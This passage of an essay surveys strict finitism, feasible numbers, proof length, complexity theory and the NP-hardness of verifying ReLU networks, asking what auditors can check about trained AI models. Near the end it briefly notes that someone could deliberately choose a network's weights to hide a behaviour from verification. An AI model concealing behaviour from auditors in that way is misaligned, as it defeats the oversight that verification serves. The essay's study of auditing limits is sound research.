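To avoid this, strict finitists would need the feasible numbers to form a collection that is both weakly infinite and weakly finite, in Dummett's terms. A collection is weakly infinite if it has an ordering with no last member, and weakly finite if, for some finite $n$, it has an ordering with no $n$th member. Yessenin-Volpin's example was the heartbeats of someone's childhood. Each seems to have a successor that also belongs to childhood, since nobody stops being a child between one heartbeat and the next. Yet childhood has no 2.5-billionth heartbeat. Dummett held that strict finitism is coherent only if such collections are possible.

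Dummett denied that they can, because of his view of vague words. Imagine a long row of dots on a background that changes from red to blue so gradually that nobody can see any difference across ten neighbouring dots. If people can tell whether something is red just by looking, then two patches that look the same must either both be red or both not be red. Applying this rule dot by dot from the red end leads to the conclusion that the blue end is red. Dummett concluded that the rules for using words like "red" are inconsistent, and that people avoid contradictions only because they never apply the rules far enough to reach one. He rejected the odd collections on the same grounds, since only vague words could pick them out.

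Dummett admitted that this is a lot to give up to refute strict finitism, and that anyone who rejects his conclusion about vague words has to accept the collections as legitimate.

### Must a strict finitist accept the premises?

Magidor (2007), in *Strict Finitism Refuted?*, questions the claim that one more step never makes a proof too long to follow. She compares it to the claim that one more grain of sand never tips a balance, which also sounds right for any particular grain but is physically false, because the grains eventually outweigh whatever is on the other side. Similarly, reading speed and lifespan limit how long a proof a person can follow, and this limit is not vague just because it may be hard to find.

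Her other objection concerns the gap of 100 in Dummett's definition of "small". Dummett allowed that a reader might doubt whether any gap of 100 separates an apodictic number from one that is not, and told that reader to choose a larger gap $k$. But if $k$ is too large to be apodictic, even 0 is not small and the argument cannot begin. So Dummett needs a number $M$ that is not apodictic, while $k$ and $M-k$ both are.

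A natural way to look for these numbers is to start with some apodictic number and keep doubling it. Within 100 doublings the result will no longer be apodictic, so some apodictic number $k$ must have been followed by a number $M = 2k$ that is not. Magidor answers that strict finitists, like other constructivists, accept that a number exists only when someone can produce it. There may be a wide range of numbers that nobody can classify as apodictic or not, and the doubling from $k$ to $M$ may fall inside it. In that case nobody could produce a pair like the 999,900 and the million in the illustration.

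Magidor's first objection is the more useful one for questions about neural networks. If "in practice" refers to a stated agent with a stated budget, the rule behind the paradox is false. A computer that has time for exactly a billion runs cannot do one more. The budget may be uncertain, and people may disagree about which budget to choose, but neither problem makes the notion incoherent.

### What reasoning on a budget looks like

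Crispin Wright replied to Dummett in 1982 that philosophers had no conclusive reason to reject a large class of familiar words that people use with confidence, because there was no definitive treatment of the heap paradox. Wright also sketched how a strict finitist would reason, and *Wright's First-Order Logic of Strict Finitism* (Yamada, 2024) develops that sketch.

Wright's sketch uses a branching tree of states of information. Each state contains the numerals that a person or team has written down so far and the equations they have verified, and each step along a branch adds one numeral or equation. "Not $A$" holds if no branch leads to a verification of $A$. "If $A$ then $B$" holds if, whenever the person or team verifies $A$, they can still go on to verify $B$.

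Oddly, in this logic the team may be able to verify $P$ and able to verify $Q$ but unable to verify both, because verifying either one leaves too little capacity for the other. Wright saw this as a threat to the rule that lets one infer "$P$ and $Q$" from $P$ and $Q$ separately. But the situation is familiar to anyone with limited resources. A regulator able to check any one of a hundred claims about a network may not be able to check all hundred.

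Yamada rebuilds Wright's logic inside ordinary mathematics, treating the numbers that a strict finitist accepts as if they were all the natural numbers. In one version, every basic statement is eventually verified on every branch. Finite models of that version fit together as the parts of a standard model of intuitionistic logic. This formally supports a principle Yamada takes from earlier writers, that a statement is verifiable in principle exactly when it is verifiable in practice with some finite extension of one's resources. The result will reassure ordinary mathematicians more than strict finitists, who do not accept the infinite set that the construction uses, but it is probably the clearest account of what "in principle" adds to "in practice".

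*Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the Sorites* (Dean, 2018) shows in a different way that the premises are consistent. As Yamada describes it, the approach keeps all the rules of ordinary arithmetic and adds four assumptions: zero is feasible, the successor of a feasible number is feasible, every number below a feasible number is feasible, and some number is not feasible. No contradiction follows, provided that induction does not apply to the word "feasible" and nobody specifies which number is infeasible.

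To see why, we can use a nonstandard model of arithmetic, a structure that obeys the usual axioms but contains extra numbers, each larger than all of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If "feasible" applies only to the ordinary numbers, all four assumptions are true, and repeatedly adding 1 to 0 never reaches an extra number. (Dean prefers to let the word apply to some of the extra numbers too.) The approach shows that one can coherently call some numbers infeasible, but it doesn't show this for $10^{12}$, which is an ordinary number.

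### A contradiction that nobody will ever reach

In 1971 the logician Rohit Parikh showed what happens if one does name the infeasible number. He added a predicate $F$, for "feasible", to ordinary arithmetic and did not allow induction to be used with it. The essential axioms are

$$F(0), \qquad F(n) \rightarrow F(n+1), \qquad \neg F(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is a particular enormous number. (Parikh's $F$ also covers the sums and products of feasible numbers.) The theory is inconsistent, because $\theta$ applications of the second axiom lead from $F(0)$ to $F(\theta)$. Parikh proved, however, that every proof of a contradiction is extremely long.

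His $\theta$ comes from a tower of powers of 2. Let $2_0 = 1$ and $2_{k+1} = 2^{2_k}$, which gives 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, followed by a number with 19,729 digits. Trlifajová reports that Parikh used $\theta = 2_{2^{1000}}$, and that any proof of a contradiction must then contain at least $2^{1000}$ symbols, or about $10^{301}$. Bozhich (1987), in *On arithmetic with the notion of "attainable number"*, found that any statement of ordinary arithmetic with a short proof in a theory of this type is also a theorem of ordinary arithmetic. Mannucci (2023), in *Model Theory of Ultrafinitism II*, defines a graded kind of consistency, in which a contradiction counts against a theory only if someone can reach it within a set depth of proof.

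It may seem strange that $\theta$ has to be so large. Nobody can apply an axiom $2^{1000}$ times, so $\theta = 2^{1000}$ ought to be safe. The reason it is not is that a proof does not have to count one step at a time. Let $G(x)$ mean that adding $2^x$ to any feasible number gives a feasible number:

$$G(x): \quad \text{for every } y, \text{ if } F(y) \text{ then } F(y + 2^x).$$

$G(0)$ is true because $2^0 = 1$. If $G(x)$ is true, then so is $G(x+1)$, because adding $2^{x+1}$ is the same as adding $2^x$ twice. $G$ therefore obeys the same two rules as $F$. Setting $y$ to 0 shows that $G(x)$ implies $F(2^x)$, so a thousand steps with $G$ prove that $2^{1000}$ is feasible.

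We can define a predicate $H$ from $G$ the same way we defined $G$ from $F$. Then $H(x)$ implies $G(2^x)$, which implies $F(2^{2^x})$. Each further definition takes a few lines and adds a level to the tower of exponents, so about a thousand definitions are enough to prove $F(2_{1000})$. Friedman (1998), in *feasibility*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, notes that abbreviations like $G$ and $H$ keep such proofs short. Another post in that discussion, also titled *feasibility*, gives this as the reason $\theta$ has to be as large as $2_{2^{1000}}$. *Model Theory of Ultrafinitism I* (Mannucci and Cherubin, 2008) gives Parikh's number as $2_{1000}$, but the short proof of $F(2_{1000})$ rules that out.

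These proofs rely on lemmas, which are proved once in a general form and then reused. Logicians call this use of a lemma a cut. Cuts can always be eliminated, but the resulting proof can be longer by a tower of exponentials.

Vladimir Sazonov used this fact to set a much lower limit on the feasible numbers. His system, FEAS, permits only normal proofs, which are roughly proofs without cuts, and only if they contain a feasible number of symbols. Suppose we know that 1 is feasible and that the sum of two feasible numbers is feasible. An ordinary proof would establish the lemma "if $n$ is feasible, so is $2n$" and use it a thousand times to reach $2^{1000}$. A normal proof has to derive "$n$ is feasible" twice, once for each half of the sum, so its length doubles whenever the number does. Reaching $2^{10}$ takes 1,024 copies of the fact that 1 is feasible, which is manageable, but reaching $2^{1000}$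 takes about $10^{301}$ copies.

This fits what Sazonov wrote in *Feasibility* (2007), another mailing-list post. Even in his system, a theory in which all feasible numbers are below $2^{10}$ is contradictory, but one with a bound of $2^{1000}$ is safe. *primer on vagueness*, a post about the system, explains that the usual proof of a contradiction contains a cut that nobody could eliminate with a feasible number of symbols. The restriction weakens logic itself, because one can't always conclude "if $A$ then $C$" from "if $A$ then $B$" and "if $B$ then $C$".

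### Hamkins on limits that move

Joel David Hamkins is uneasy about restrictions of this sort. A mathematical theory normally consists of axioms to which the standard rules of logic apply, and mathematicians reason about its formulas and proofs in a background theory, the metatheory. Hamkins regards it as circular for strict finitists to admit only feasible proofs in the metatheory, because they have to know what "feasible" means before they can state the theory that was supposed to explain it.

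He adds that strict finitists can make the same complaint about everyone else. The standard metatheory already includes a good deal of arithmetic and allows the expression $1+1+\cdots+1$ with $2^{100}$ ones, which nobody could have finished writing even at millions of symbols per second since the beginning of time. Hamkins judges the dispute to be at a standstill. But the strict finitist seems to have the better case when the question is what some agent can check, because that question is partly about the limit on the proofs the agent can write down.

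Other ultrafinitists posit a largest number, $N$. Hamkins objects that any choice of $N$ is ad hoc, because arithmetic can be extended beyond it. Suppose that $N$ is 100. The largest number whose square exists is then 10, so we can write strings of five digits, such as 40,713, without treating them as numbers. Adding or multiplying these strings by the methods taught in school never requires a number larger than 100. Somebody whose numbers stop at 100 can therefore do arithmetic up to 99,999, and can repeat the construction from there.

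Hamkins proposes instead that strict finitism is best understood as a form of potentialism, the view that mathematical objects come into existence in stages and never all at once. Each stage, or "world", contains the numbers that are feasible with certain resources. Something is possible if it holds in some larger world. If each world has a largest number, that number has no successor in its own world but has one in some larger world, so every number could have a successor. Yessenin-Volpin's increasingly slow answers fit this view, since he would always accept another number if Friedman waited.

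Numbers need not become feasible in order of size. A googolplex, $10^{10^{100}}$, is easy to describe and reason about; for instance, it is obviously even. A typical number below it has about $10^{100}$ digits with no pattern, so nobody could ever specify it. Hamkins suggests that a googolplex might therefore come into existence before most of the numbers below it.

Hamkins thinks that the disagreement between potentialists and ordinary mathematicians matters little if all the worlds grow towards the same limit. In that case, one can translate any statement about all the numbers into a statement about the numbers there could be, and the translation is true exactly when the original is. Yamada's principle has a similar effect, because it turns "in principle" into "in practice, with more resources". Both accounts assume that more resources are always available, which may not be true in the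 physical world.

### A ceiling set by physics

The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could have performed at most about $10^{120}$ elementary operations since the Big Bang. In quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how quickly it can change from one distinguishable state to another. Lloyd reached his estimate by applying this limit to all the energy in the observable universe, treating the universe as a single computer.

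The number of possible images exceeds this figure even when the images are small. An image of 20 by 20 pixels, each black or white, has 400 pixels and therefore $2^{400}$ possible values, or about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$. If a computer made of everything in the observable universe had been processing these images since the Big Bang, using one operation for each, it would be less than halfway through.

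| Image size | Possible images | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | $3.4 \times 10^{7}$ | 34 seconds |
| 7 × 7 | $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ | 18 years |
| 8 × 8 | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 580,000 years |
| 19 × 19 | $4.7 \times 10^{108}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{95}$ years |
| 20 × 20 | $2.6 \times 10^{120}$ | $8 \times 10^{106}$ years |

A factor of 2.6 means little when the estimate is so rough. But one operation per image is far too few, since even a single unit connected to all 400 pixels needs hundreds, which brings the total to about $10^{123}$. At 21 by 21 pixels, there are more than $10^{132}$ images.

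The limit on operations gives a clear sense in which a finite task can be too large to count as possible. No agent in the history of the observable universe could have run a network on every 20 by 20 image, whatever its budget or engineering skill. Faster machines barely help, since a thousandfold increase in speed allows only ten more pixels. The heap paradox does not arise, because the fixed limit makes it false that one more operation is always possible.

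Where exactly the ceiling lies is less clear. Lloyd's figure depends on the present age of the universe, so it rises over time, and it limits operations rather than memory. Mannucci and Cherubin warn against tying logic to such figures, because new physics could show that the estimates were far too low. They prefer to say what is feasible in a context, which specifies the time, memory and methods available. Other proposed ceilings are much lower. Yessenin-Volpin's was $10^{12}$, and Kornai (2025), in *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, argues from the limits of human knowledge for an upper bound of $10^{40}$ or less. An auditor doing a million runs per second for one year could not finish the 7 by 7 images, so whether the ceiling is $10^{40}$ or $10^{120}$ makes no practical difference to that auditor.

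A ceiling on operations also does not limit how many cases a proof can cover. The proof that $2_{1000}$ is feasible can be short, even though the number is far beyond anything in physics, because its lemmas hold for every $x$ at once. As with the network that finds the larger of two numbers, one short argument can cover every 20 by 20 image. For example, a unit might add up the 400 pixels of an image, counting black as 1 and white as 0, then subtract 400 and apply a ReLU. The sum is never more than 400, so the output is 0 for all $2^{400}$ images.

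## Does polynomial time capture what is feasible for one trained network?

Computer scientists usually count a method as feasible if its running time is polynomial in the input's length, rather than setting a fixed ceiling such as $10^{40}$ or $10^{120}$ operations. This convention is called Cobham's thesis, after Alan Cobham, who defended it in 1965. It works very well for classifying problems, but a trained network is a single object of fixed size, so it is not obvious that the thesis applies to it.

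Polynomial time is appealing partly because it does not depend on details. If one polynomial-time method uses another as a subroutine, the combination still takes polynomial time. Ordinary types of computer can also imitate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so the same problems count as feasible on all of them. A fixed power such as $n^3$ would lack these advantages. For example, a cubic method applied to the output of another cubic method can take $n^9$ steps.

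### A limit that grows with the input

Gorbow and Linnebo build a philosophy of arithmetic on Cobham's thesis. Their view, feasibilism, lies between strict finitism and intuitionism. The three views differ in how far they idealise the person or computer that carries out a mathematical construction.

| Limit on the computer | View | Can it double any number? | Can it raise 2 to any number? |
|---|---|---|---|
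| A fixed amount of time | Strict finitism | No | No |
| Time polynomial in the input's length | Feasibilism | Yes | No |
| None | Intuitionism | Yes | Yes |

A number's length here is how many binary digits it has. Doubling a number adds one digit. In binary, $2^n$ is a 1 followed by $n$ zeros, so writing it takes at least $n$ steps. That is exponentially more than the length of $n$. For example, $10^{12}$ has 40 binary digits, but $2^{10^{12}}$ has a trillion and one.

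Feasibilism avoids the heap paradox because "feasible" describes methods, not numbers. Adding 1 takes about as many steps as the number has digits, so the method is feasible for numbers of every length, and there is no last feasible number. Gorbow and Linnebo also object that a fixed limit reflects the capacities of a particular agent, whereas scientists look for general principles.

That is a good reason to prefer feasibilism as a philosophy of mathematics, but a much weaker reason to use it when asking whether a regulator can check a claim about a network, because the answer depends on the resources that regulator has. Feasibilism escapes the paradox partly by not classifying individual cases as feasible or infeasible. It doesn't rule out a number with $10^{1757}$ digits, for example, because copying the number out takes time proportional to its length.

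### What Buss's arithmetic adds

To make their view precise, Gorbow and Linnebo adopt a system of bounded arithmetic that the logician Samuel Buss developed in the 1980s. It weakens ordinary induction, which reaches a number $n$ by adding 1 to zero $n$ times. Buss's version is

$$\text{if } \varphi(0), \text{ and } \varphi(\lfloor x/2 \rfloor) \text{ implies } \varphi(x) \text{ for every } x, \text{ then } \varphi(x) \text{ for every } x.$$

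Halving a number and rounding down removes its last binary digit, so the rule builds a number up digit by digit and reaches $10^{12}$ in 40 steps instead of a trillion. Buss also requires $\varphi$ to have, roughly, the form "there is a $y$, not much longer than $x$, that passes a quick test". These are the statements that have certificates, so they correspond to the class NP.

Buss proved that the functions the system can define in this way and prove to have a value for every input are exactly the polynomial-time functions. If the system proves that every $x$ has a suitable $y$, then some polynomial-time method finds such a $y$. Gorbow and Linnebo call an object that verifies a statement a "realizer". For each theorem of the right form, one polynomial-time method builds a realizer and another checks it. This fits Dummett's demand for constructions that people can carry out and recognise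 as proofs.

One theorem of this kind is that every network, given any input, has a complete record of activations. The realizer is that record, which can be produced by running the network and checked by repeating the arithmetic. If the statement "this network has an input that leads to a forbidden output" is true, its realizer is such an input, but there may be no quick way to find one.

Gorbow and Linnebo state in their draft that for every formula of the right form, whether or not it is a theorem, a polynomial-time function supplies a realizer whenever the formula is true. This claim is too strong, because such functions would solve every problem in NP, making P equal to NP. Buss's result covers only theorems, and the facts a safety researcher wants to know about a particular model are rarely theorems about all networks.

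### Any single question has a fast algorithm

Suppose we want to know whether any prompt of up to 1,000 tokens makes a certain model produce a certain forbidden sentence. Either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct, so the question has a constant-time algorithm. Nobody knows which program is correct, but in complexity theory it is enough that one exists. The Riemann hypothesis has a constant-time algorithm in the same sense.

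So it makes no sense to say that a single question about a single network is NP-hard or takes exponential time. These terms apply only to a set of questions in which something varies, most obviously the network.

One can treat the model as a member of a family of ever larger networks and ask how the work grows across the family. The trouble is that every network belongs to many families, which can give opposite verdicts. Suppose we want the highest output of a network with one layer of $k$ ReLU units when its inputs range from 0 to 1. If there are two inputs, each unit switches on or off along a line in the plane, and $k$ lines cut the plane into at most

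$$1 + k + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

regions. Within one region, no unit switches, so the output is a linear function and reaches its maximum at a corner. A network with 100 units has at most 5,051 regions, and a computer can go through them all in a moment.

If the number of inputs grows along with the number of units, $k$ units can make $2^k$ regions, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 units. The same method then takes exponential time, and verification is NP-hard for networks in general. The XOR network, with two inputs and two units, belongs to both families, and its two parallel lines make only three regions in either case.

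### Asking many questions

Letting the questions vary instead still leaves the problem easy in the asymptotic sense, as long as the questions are of limited length. A laboratory rarely wants just one answer, and a program that only prints "no" is useless to someone with a thousand different forbidden sentences to ask about. But there are finitely many questions of limited length, so a program could store all the answers in a table and look each one up quickly.

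The table is too large, so to rule it out we have to count the length of the program and the computation needed to build it, as well as the time per answer. We are then comparing actual quantities and no longer need a growth rate. Suppose a laboratory uses $10^{22}$ operations to find a simpler algorithm that matches its model, and can then answer each question in $10^{12}$. A million answers add only $10^{18}$ operations to the total. If every question needed a fresh search of $10^{20}$ operations, a million answers would take $10^{26}$, about ten thousand times as many.

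### The length of the shortest proof

Another concrete quantity is the length of the shortest proof. A program that prints "no" has not proved anything, so the trick with the two programs doesn't work here. A provable statement about one network has a shortest proof in any given system, and the length of that proof sets a minimum on the cost of checking it. (The cost of finding it may be far greater.)

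This length depends on the system. Anyone can make a proof one line long by adding the conclusion as an axiom. Even respectable systems can differ enormously, as Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 in what people now call the speed-up theorem. For any computable function, however fast it grows, a suitable stronger system shortens some proofs by more than that function. Consider this sentence:

*This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols.*

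Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The sentence in question states that it has no proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols. If it had such a proof, it would be false, and Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. So if Peano arithmetic proves only truths, the sentence is true. It can then also be proved in Peano arithmetic, by checking every string of fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols to confirm that none is a proof of it. But because the sentence is true, any proof of it in Peano arithmetic must have at least $10^{100}$ symbols. In a stronger system that can establish that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, the argument that the sentence is true becomes a proof of manageable length.

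Gödel's kind of sentence is artificial. George Boolos gave a more natural example in "A Curious Inference" (1987), with five premises:

$$f(n,1) = 2, \qquad f(1,x+1) = f(1,x)+2, \qquad f(n+1,x+1) = f(n, f(n+1,x)),$$

$$D(1), \qquad D(x) \rightarrow D(x+1).$$

The conclusion, $D(f(5,5))$, obviously follows, since $D$ is true of 1 and, whenever it is true of a number, it is also true of the next. The last two premises have the same form as Parikh's axioms for feasible numbers. The function $f$ grows very fast: $f(1,x)$ is $2x$, $f(2,x)$ is $2^x$, $f(3,x)$ is a tower of $x$ twos, and $f(4,4)$ is a tower of 65,536 twos.

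First-order logic allows generalisations about objects but not about sets of objects. Boolos showed that in a standard system of first-order logic, every derivation of the conclusion has at least $f(4,4)$ symbols. In second-order logic, which also allows generalisations about sets, a derivation fits on a page or so. Some numbers belong to every set that contains 1 and is closed under adding 1, and the derivation shows that applying $f$ to two such numbers gives another. So $f(5,5)$ belongs to every such set, including the set of things that have $D$.

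Proofs of claims about a network's outputs never need to be quite this long, because listing every input with its output is itself a proof. For passages of 1,000 tokens, that list has about $10^{4699}$ rows, which is less than a tower of five twos but still far too many to check. The choice of proof system also matters at sizes far below Boolos's. The unit that adds up 400 black and white pixels and subtracts 400 has a short proof that its output is always 0, but only in a system with rules for reasoning about sums. A system that could only list cases would need $2^{400}$ of them. Anyone who says that a property of a network has no short proof therefore has to name the system, and an auditor has to decide which systems to trust.

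### Polynomial costs that nobody can pay

Cobham's thesis is also sometimes wrong about what people can actually compute. Some polynomial methods need far too many operations to run on a large network. Epoch AI, which researches trends in computing, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Developers often keep such figures private, so there may have been larger runs. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took no more than $10^{26}$ operations, though a reply to that post points out that Anthropic's largest models may have taken more.

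For a network with $10^{12}$ parameters (weights and biases), the costs compare as follows, if we ignore constant factors.

| Cost of the method | Operations | Compared with $5 \times 10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | $10^{12}$ | 500 trillion times cheaper |
| $n^2$ | $10^{24}$ | 500 times cheaper |
| $n^{2.5}$ | $10^{30}$ | 2,000 times as expensive |
| $n^3$ | $10^{36}$ | 2 billion times as expensive |

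A large laboratory could afford the quadratic method as long as it didn't have to store a number for each pair of parameters. At two bytes each, those numbers would take up two trillion terabytes.

The cubic method is out of reach. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a run of $10^{36}$ operations would be about 13 years away, but it is hard to see how it could. Even at several trillion operations per joule, which would be good for a current chip, such a run would use as much energy as the world consumes in centuries.

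### Exponential methods that usually work

The thesis also fails in the other direction. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition requires at least one of three variables, or their negations, to be true. 3-SAT is NP-hard, yet engineers who check chip designs routinely use programs called SAT solvers on formulas with millions of variables. A typical solver sets a variable, derives the consequences, and continues until it reaches a contradiction. It then adds a condition that rules out the combination of settings responsible.

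The same programs can fail on tiny formulas. For example, the claim that 20 pigeons fit into 19 holes with no two sharing can be written as a formula with just 380 variables, and counting shows that it can't be satisfied. But most solvers rely on a proof system called resolution, which combines two conditions to get a third, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of this fact grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. Proof systems that can express counting arguments have short proofs of the same fact, so the difficulty comes from the method.

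Until October 2026, theorists widely assumed that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. This was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and it is false. OpenAI's models found an algorithm for formulas with $n$ variables whose running time, as Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is a polynomial factor times

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

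Anthropic followed with its own proof in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than $n$. If the constant hidden by the $O$ is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is at least $n$ for every formula with between 16 and 65,536 variables, so the bound is no better than trying every assignment. The exponent falls to half of $n$ only when $n$ reaches $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. This is a major discovery about 3-SAT, but it will probably not help anyone solve a formula they could not solve before.

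Leslie Goldberg, a complexity theorist quoted in Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026), does not regard the algorithm as progress towards settling P versus NP. The algorithm does not help with some other problems in NP, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. NP-hardness results about networks are unaffected. The hypothesis no longer supports results that derive an exponential running time from it, though Fortnow notes that their conclusions may still be true.

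### The simplex method and smoothed analysis

Linear programming is the problem of maximising a linear expression under linear constraints, such as finding the highest output of a ReLU network within one of its regions. The constraints define a shape with flat faces, and if there is a maximum, at least one corner attains it. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves from corner to corner along the edges and never lowers the value. It usually needs few moves on practical problems. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed distorted cubes on which it visits every corner, and a cube in 50 dimensions has about $10^{15}$ corners.

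A small version of their trap is to maximise $100x_1 + 10x_2 + x_3$, where no variable is negative and

$$x_1 \le 1, \qquad 20x_1 + x_2 \le 100, \qquad 200x_1 + 20x_2 + x_3 \le 10{,}000.$$

Dantzig's rule is to increase the variable with the largest coefficient. Starting from the corner where all three variables are zero, it increases $x_1$ first and visits all seven other corners, reaching the best one last. That corner, where $x_3 = 10{,}000$ and the others are 0, is one move from the start. If we measure $x_3$ in thousands, its coefficient becomes 1,000 and the rule goes straight there. Other methods can also avoid the long route. Bárász and Vempala, in *A New Approach to Strongly Polynomial Linear Programming*, proved that two versions of their approach work efficiently on a class of shapes that included every difficult example then known for variants of the simplex method.

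Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained in 2001 why such traps seldom matter. In their smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the worst possible input $x$, and then every number in it receives a small random error of typical size $\sigma$. The cost of a method is its average running time $T$ over these errors, for the adversary's best choice:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_g\left[T(x + \sigma g)\right].$$

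Here $g$ is random noise. If $\sigma$ is zero, this is the ordinary worst case. Spielman and Teng proved that one version of the simplex method has an expected running time polynomial in the size of the problem and in $1/\sigma$. Some inputs make the method slow, but small random changes to those inputs usually make them fast to solve.

Two results that OpenAI released on 24 November 2026 further sharpen the contrast between theory and practice. One disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, states as a polynomial limit on how many edges separate any two corners of such a shape. A simplex method that visits only exact corners therefore can't always run in polynomial time, whatever rule it uses to choose edges. But Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, gives the dimension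 of the smallest counterexample in the construction as $10^{10^{19}}$, and adds that real solvers don't restrict themselves to exact corners anyway. They use tricks such as slightly shifting the constraints, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with shifted constraints run in polynomial time.

The other result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, one in which the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method has been known to be polynomial since 1979, but only weakly, because it can need more operations when the numbers in the data have more digits. Euclid's method for common factors similarly needs more divisions for longer numbers, even though it always starts with two. Stephen Smale included the search for a strongly polynomial algorithm in his 1998 list of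 mathematical problems for the next century.

The new algorithm may not replace existing software. The ellipsoid method had a polynomial guarantee that the simplex method lacked, but people still preferred the simplex method because it was faster in practice.

Trained networks may be as tractable as most linear programs. Training starts from random weights and uses noisy data, so it probably doesn't produce anything as delicately balanced as Klee and Minty's cubes. But an auditor has to assess one particular network, and a proof about a network with slightly different weights doesn't necessarily apply to it. Someone who wants to hide a behaviour can also choose the weights deliberately, and a result averaged over random errors offers no protection against that.

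Often the only way to learn how long a method takes on a given network is to run it with a set time limit. If it finishes with a proof, its worst-case running time no longer matters for that network. If it runs out of time, a different method may still succeed. Polynomial bounds are more useful for planning how to analyze larger networks. If the next model has ten times as many parameters, a quadratic method that took a week will take about two years on the same computers, and a cubic method that took a week will take about nineteen.

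## How hard is it to prove what a network does on every input?

Many claims about networks that matter for safety have the form "no input of one kind leads to an output of another kind." Testing can't establish such a claim, because each test covers a single input. Verification tries to prove it for all the relevant inputs at once. Given a network $f$, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $F$ of forbidden outputs, the verification problem is to decide whether any $x$ in $X$ has $f(x)$ in $F$. Such an $x$ is called a counterexample.

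Local robustness is the property that researchers study most, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). For a photograph that a network correctly labels "dog", $X$ contains every image whose pixel values all lie within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the photograph's, and $F$ contains every output that ranks another label above "dog". A counterexample is an image that looks the same to a person but gets a different label.

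### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

Verification is NP-hard because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT. Here is a 3-SAT formula with three conditions, or clauses:

$$(x_1 \vee x_2 \vee x_3) \wedge (\neg x_1 \vee \neg x_2 \vee x_3) \wedge (\neg x_1 \vee x_2 \vee \neg x_3).$$

Each clause requires at least one of its three parts, or literals, to be true. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, $\neg x$ becomes $1 - x$. Let $s$ be the sum of the literals in a clause, which for the second clause is $(1-x_1) + (1-x_2) + x_3$. Then

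$$1 - \mathrm{relu}(1 - s)$$

is 0 if all the literals are false and 1 if at least one is true. Adding these values up gives the number of clauses that hold, so the formula has a solution if some choice of zeros and ones makes the total 3.

But a network also accepts fractions. Setting every variable to ½ makes $s$ equal to 1.5 in every clause, so every 3-SAT formula would appear to have a solution. To prevent this, we subtract a penalty for each variable:

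$$x - \mathrm{relu}(2x - 1).$$

This equals $x$ up to ½ and $1 - x$ from there on. It is zero at 0 and 1 and positive everywhere between them.

| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | $s$ for each clause | Clause total | Penalties | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| ½, ½, ½ | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If $X$ contains all inputs between 0 and 1, the output never exceeds 3, and some input reaches 3 if and only if the formula has a solution. We can therefore solve the puzzle by using a verifier to look for a counterexample to the claim that every output is below 3. With $v$ variables and $c$ clauses, the network needs just one layer of $c + 2v$ units: one for each clause, one for each penalty and one to pass on each $x$. A polynomial-time verifier would thus solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

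Katz, Barrett and colleagues proposed a reduction of this kind in *Reluplex* (2017), which also presented an early verifier. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed with the conclusion but found mistakes in the proof. The original method for forcing inputs to be 0 or 1 also allowed every fraction in between. They replaced it with the penalty above, with its sign reversed, and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one layer and one output.

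The other mistake was that Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate without showing that a real-valued counterexample never needs too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once those are fixed, the network is linear, and a suitable input can be found by linear programming. Their extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), gives the missing limit on digits, so a counterexample can also serve as a short certificate.

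### Why safety is harder to certify than failure

The question "Does any input lead to a forbidden output?" is in NP because failures have short certificates. The opposite question, "Do all inputs avoid forbidden outputs?", is in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. People who want assurance about a network want the answer to this second question to be "yes".

A cleverer certificate of safety might exist, but if it gave every network without failures a polynomial-length proof, NP would equal coNP, as Isac, Barrett and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Most complexity theorists doubt that the two classes are equal, though nobody has proved that they differ. Proving it would also prove that P and NP differ.

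If the classes differ, some safe networks have no short proof of safety. A particular network may still have one; for example, the network that finds the larger of two numbers does.

### Few inputs, many layers and long texts

For a network with one layer of $n$ ReLUs and $d$ inputs, the number of linear regions grows roughly as $n^d$, so verification takes time polynomial in $n$ if $d$ is fixed. With 100 units and 10 inputs, there are about $10^{20}$ regions, too many to check one by one. A method that took roughly $2^d n^3$ steps would need only about a billion steps.

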